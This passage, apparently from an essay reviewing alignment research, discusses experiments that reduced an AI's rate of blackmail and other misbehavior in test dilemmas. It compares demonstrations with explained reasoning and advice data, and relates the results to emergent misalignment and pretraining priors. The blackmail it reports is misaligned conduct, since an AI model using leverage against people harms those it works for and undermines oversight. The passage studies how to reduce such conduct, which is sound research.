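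The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar dilemmas in which the assistant behaved well. This was a form of demonstration. They then rewrote the responses in various ways, and finally tried a different kind of situation, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and asks Claude for advice. The table gives the average rate of misbehavior over the three tests:

| Training data | Amount of text | Misbehavior |
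|---|---|---|
| No further training | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas with good choices | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas with good choices and ethical reasoning | About 30 million | About 3% |
| The same, with more examples | About 85 million | About 1% |
| Advice to users about their dilemmas | 3 million | About 1% |

The first result is surprising because the rate fell by only seven points, even though every example showed an assistant resisting a temptation very much like those in the tests. Those examples fit the rule "resist this particular temptation" as well as they fit "don't blackmail people". Responses in which the assistant explained its choice were far more effective, and the advice data worked as well as a dataset about similar dilemmas that was 28 times as large.

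Kutasov and colleagues conclude that teaching the reasons for good behavior can work better than demonstrating the behavior alone. Their experiment doesn't completely isolate the effect of the reasons, because the better responses may have differed in attitude as well as in how much they explained. To get those responses, the researchers gave Claude extra instructions about honesty, openness and respect for rules, then removed the instructions before training.

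Claude had rewritten each response in the advice data to follow its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how it should behave and why. Without this last rewrite, the misbehavior rate was 19%, so the change of situation did little by itself and the content of the responses was crucial. But the rewriting could have improved the reasoning, the conclusions or the tone, so there is a similar question about which change mattered.

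The researchers also used an automated audit for many other kinds of misbehavior to check whether the improvements extended beyond the three tests. Training on similar dilemmas didn't reduce the problems found in the audit, and the model trained on advice did best in the audit's overall category for misbehavior. A developer who looked only at the three tests could therefore have thought that 85 million tokens of similar dilemmas had solved the problem.

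A result in the appendix complements the work on inoculation. Claude was trained on well-behaved responses to a prompt that told it to stop at nothing to achieve its goals. This reduced misbehavior more than training on the same kind of response without the prompt. The prompt couldn't explain the good behavior, so training had to change the model more.

Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about well-behaved AIs. A large dataset of this kind cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the text contained no dilemmas like those in the tests. The improvement lasted through later reinforcement learning.

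OpenAI's *How far does alignment midtraining generalize?* reports less encouraging results for similar training. Documents about badly behaved AIs made a model behave worse in situations like those in the documents, but the effect mostly disappeared after later training in reasoning. In more realistic tests, it made little difference whether the documents showed good or bad behavior. The two companies used different models, documents and later training, so the results don't contradict each other, but they make it risky to assume that Anthropic's method works elsewhere.

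Seven months after Anthropic published its successes, Jack Lindsey, also at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* (December 2026) that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behavior only in narrow contexts. The two accounts are compatible, since Kutasov and colleagues also found that the most obvious training data generalized poorly, and their better results cover a limited set of tests, mostly on mid-sized and small models.

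### Simple rules and familiar rules

One explanation for why a model learns one rule when several fit the feedback is that training favors the simplest rule. Another is that training favors the rule that was most probable given the model's pretraining, the earlier stage in which it learned to predict text. In Bayesian terms, which training follows only loosely, feedback that fits two rules equally well does not change the odds between them. The two explanations differ over what sets the odds before the feedback.

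Simplicity explains the crudest results well. "Refuse everything" is about as simple as a rule can be, and the model trained only on refusals learned it. Simplicity might also explain emergent misalignment, since "be malicious" is shorter than "be malicious, but only when writing code". But a rule that is short in English may not be simple for a model. If "be malicious" is easy for a model to learn, that is probably because its pretraining data included many villains, in which case the explanation from simplicity is nearly the same as the explanation from pretraining.

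The experiment with Alice and Bob distinguishes between them better. The same prompts worked or failed depending on what the model had learned beforehand, which a measure of simplicity based only on the new examples can't explain. Kutasov and colleagues likewise found that stories about AIs changed what a model did after the same chat training. They suggest that when safety training doesn't cover a situation, a model falls back on what it learned in pretraining, and so treats the blackmail test as the start of a dramatic story. This is supported by the finding that Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved much more when the AI in the scenario had another name.

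A model can also have a useful rule available before any safety training. *Base Models Can Reason By Taking a Cue From Training Data* (2026) used 250 safe and 200 unsafe requests to test a model that had only been pretrained. Starting its responses with a short opening containing "Okay" made its refusals more selective, closer to those of versions with further training. Safety training may work partly by making such existing behavior more likely.

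Penalties seem especially likely to make a model repeat its existing habits, since Zhu and colleagues found that the penalties they studied shifted probability toward options that were already likely. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning* (2025) describes a similar effect in DPO on responses that the model didn't write itself. Rejecting the Cusco answer could therefore make the model rely more on the phrases about travel and health that it already uses most.

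On this evidence, the explanation from pretraining is the stronger of the two, but it's hard to use for prediction. Nobody can list the rules a model might learn and how likely each one is at the start, and D'Amour and colleagues' results suggest that chance also affects which rule a model learns. OpenAI's results show that later training can erase the influence of earlier documents, so "pretraining" has to include everything the model learned before the feedback.

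Both explanations resemble Quine's view that people prefer simple theories and revise their beliefs as little as possible. The closest parallel is inoculation prompting, where an instruction to speak Spanish explains the Spanish answers, much as a wrong turn would explain the missing houses on Elm Street, so the model's general tendency to speak English need not change.

The comparison with Quine fails for emergent misalignment. Quine's thinker prefers local changes, but a model that learns to write insecure code also changes its attitude to humanity, when it could have changed only how it writes code. A small change to the parameters can have very wide effects on behavior, and training has no step that compares the possible revisions and picks the least disruptive.

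Forcing a model to change less doesn't fully solve this. When Stephan and colleagues required the model to keep all its token probabilities close to the original's on unrelated prompts, it followed the instruction much less well on prompts where the instruction applied. Requiring the model only to imitate the original's answers to the unrelated prompts was less strict and worked better.

Quine's thinker also revises her beliefs when they conflict. A model can have conflicting tendencies in different situations, and ordinary training doesn't force it to reconcile them. Kutasov and colleagues trained models on Claude's constitution, and some still gave one answer when asked what they believed and another when asked what Claude believed.
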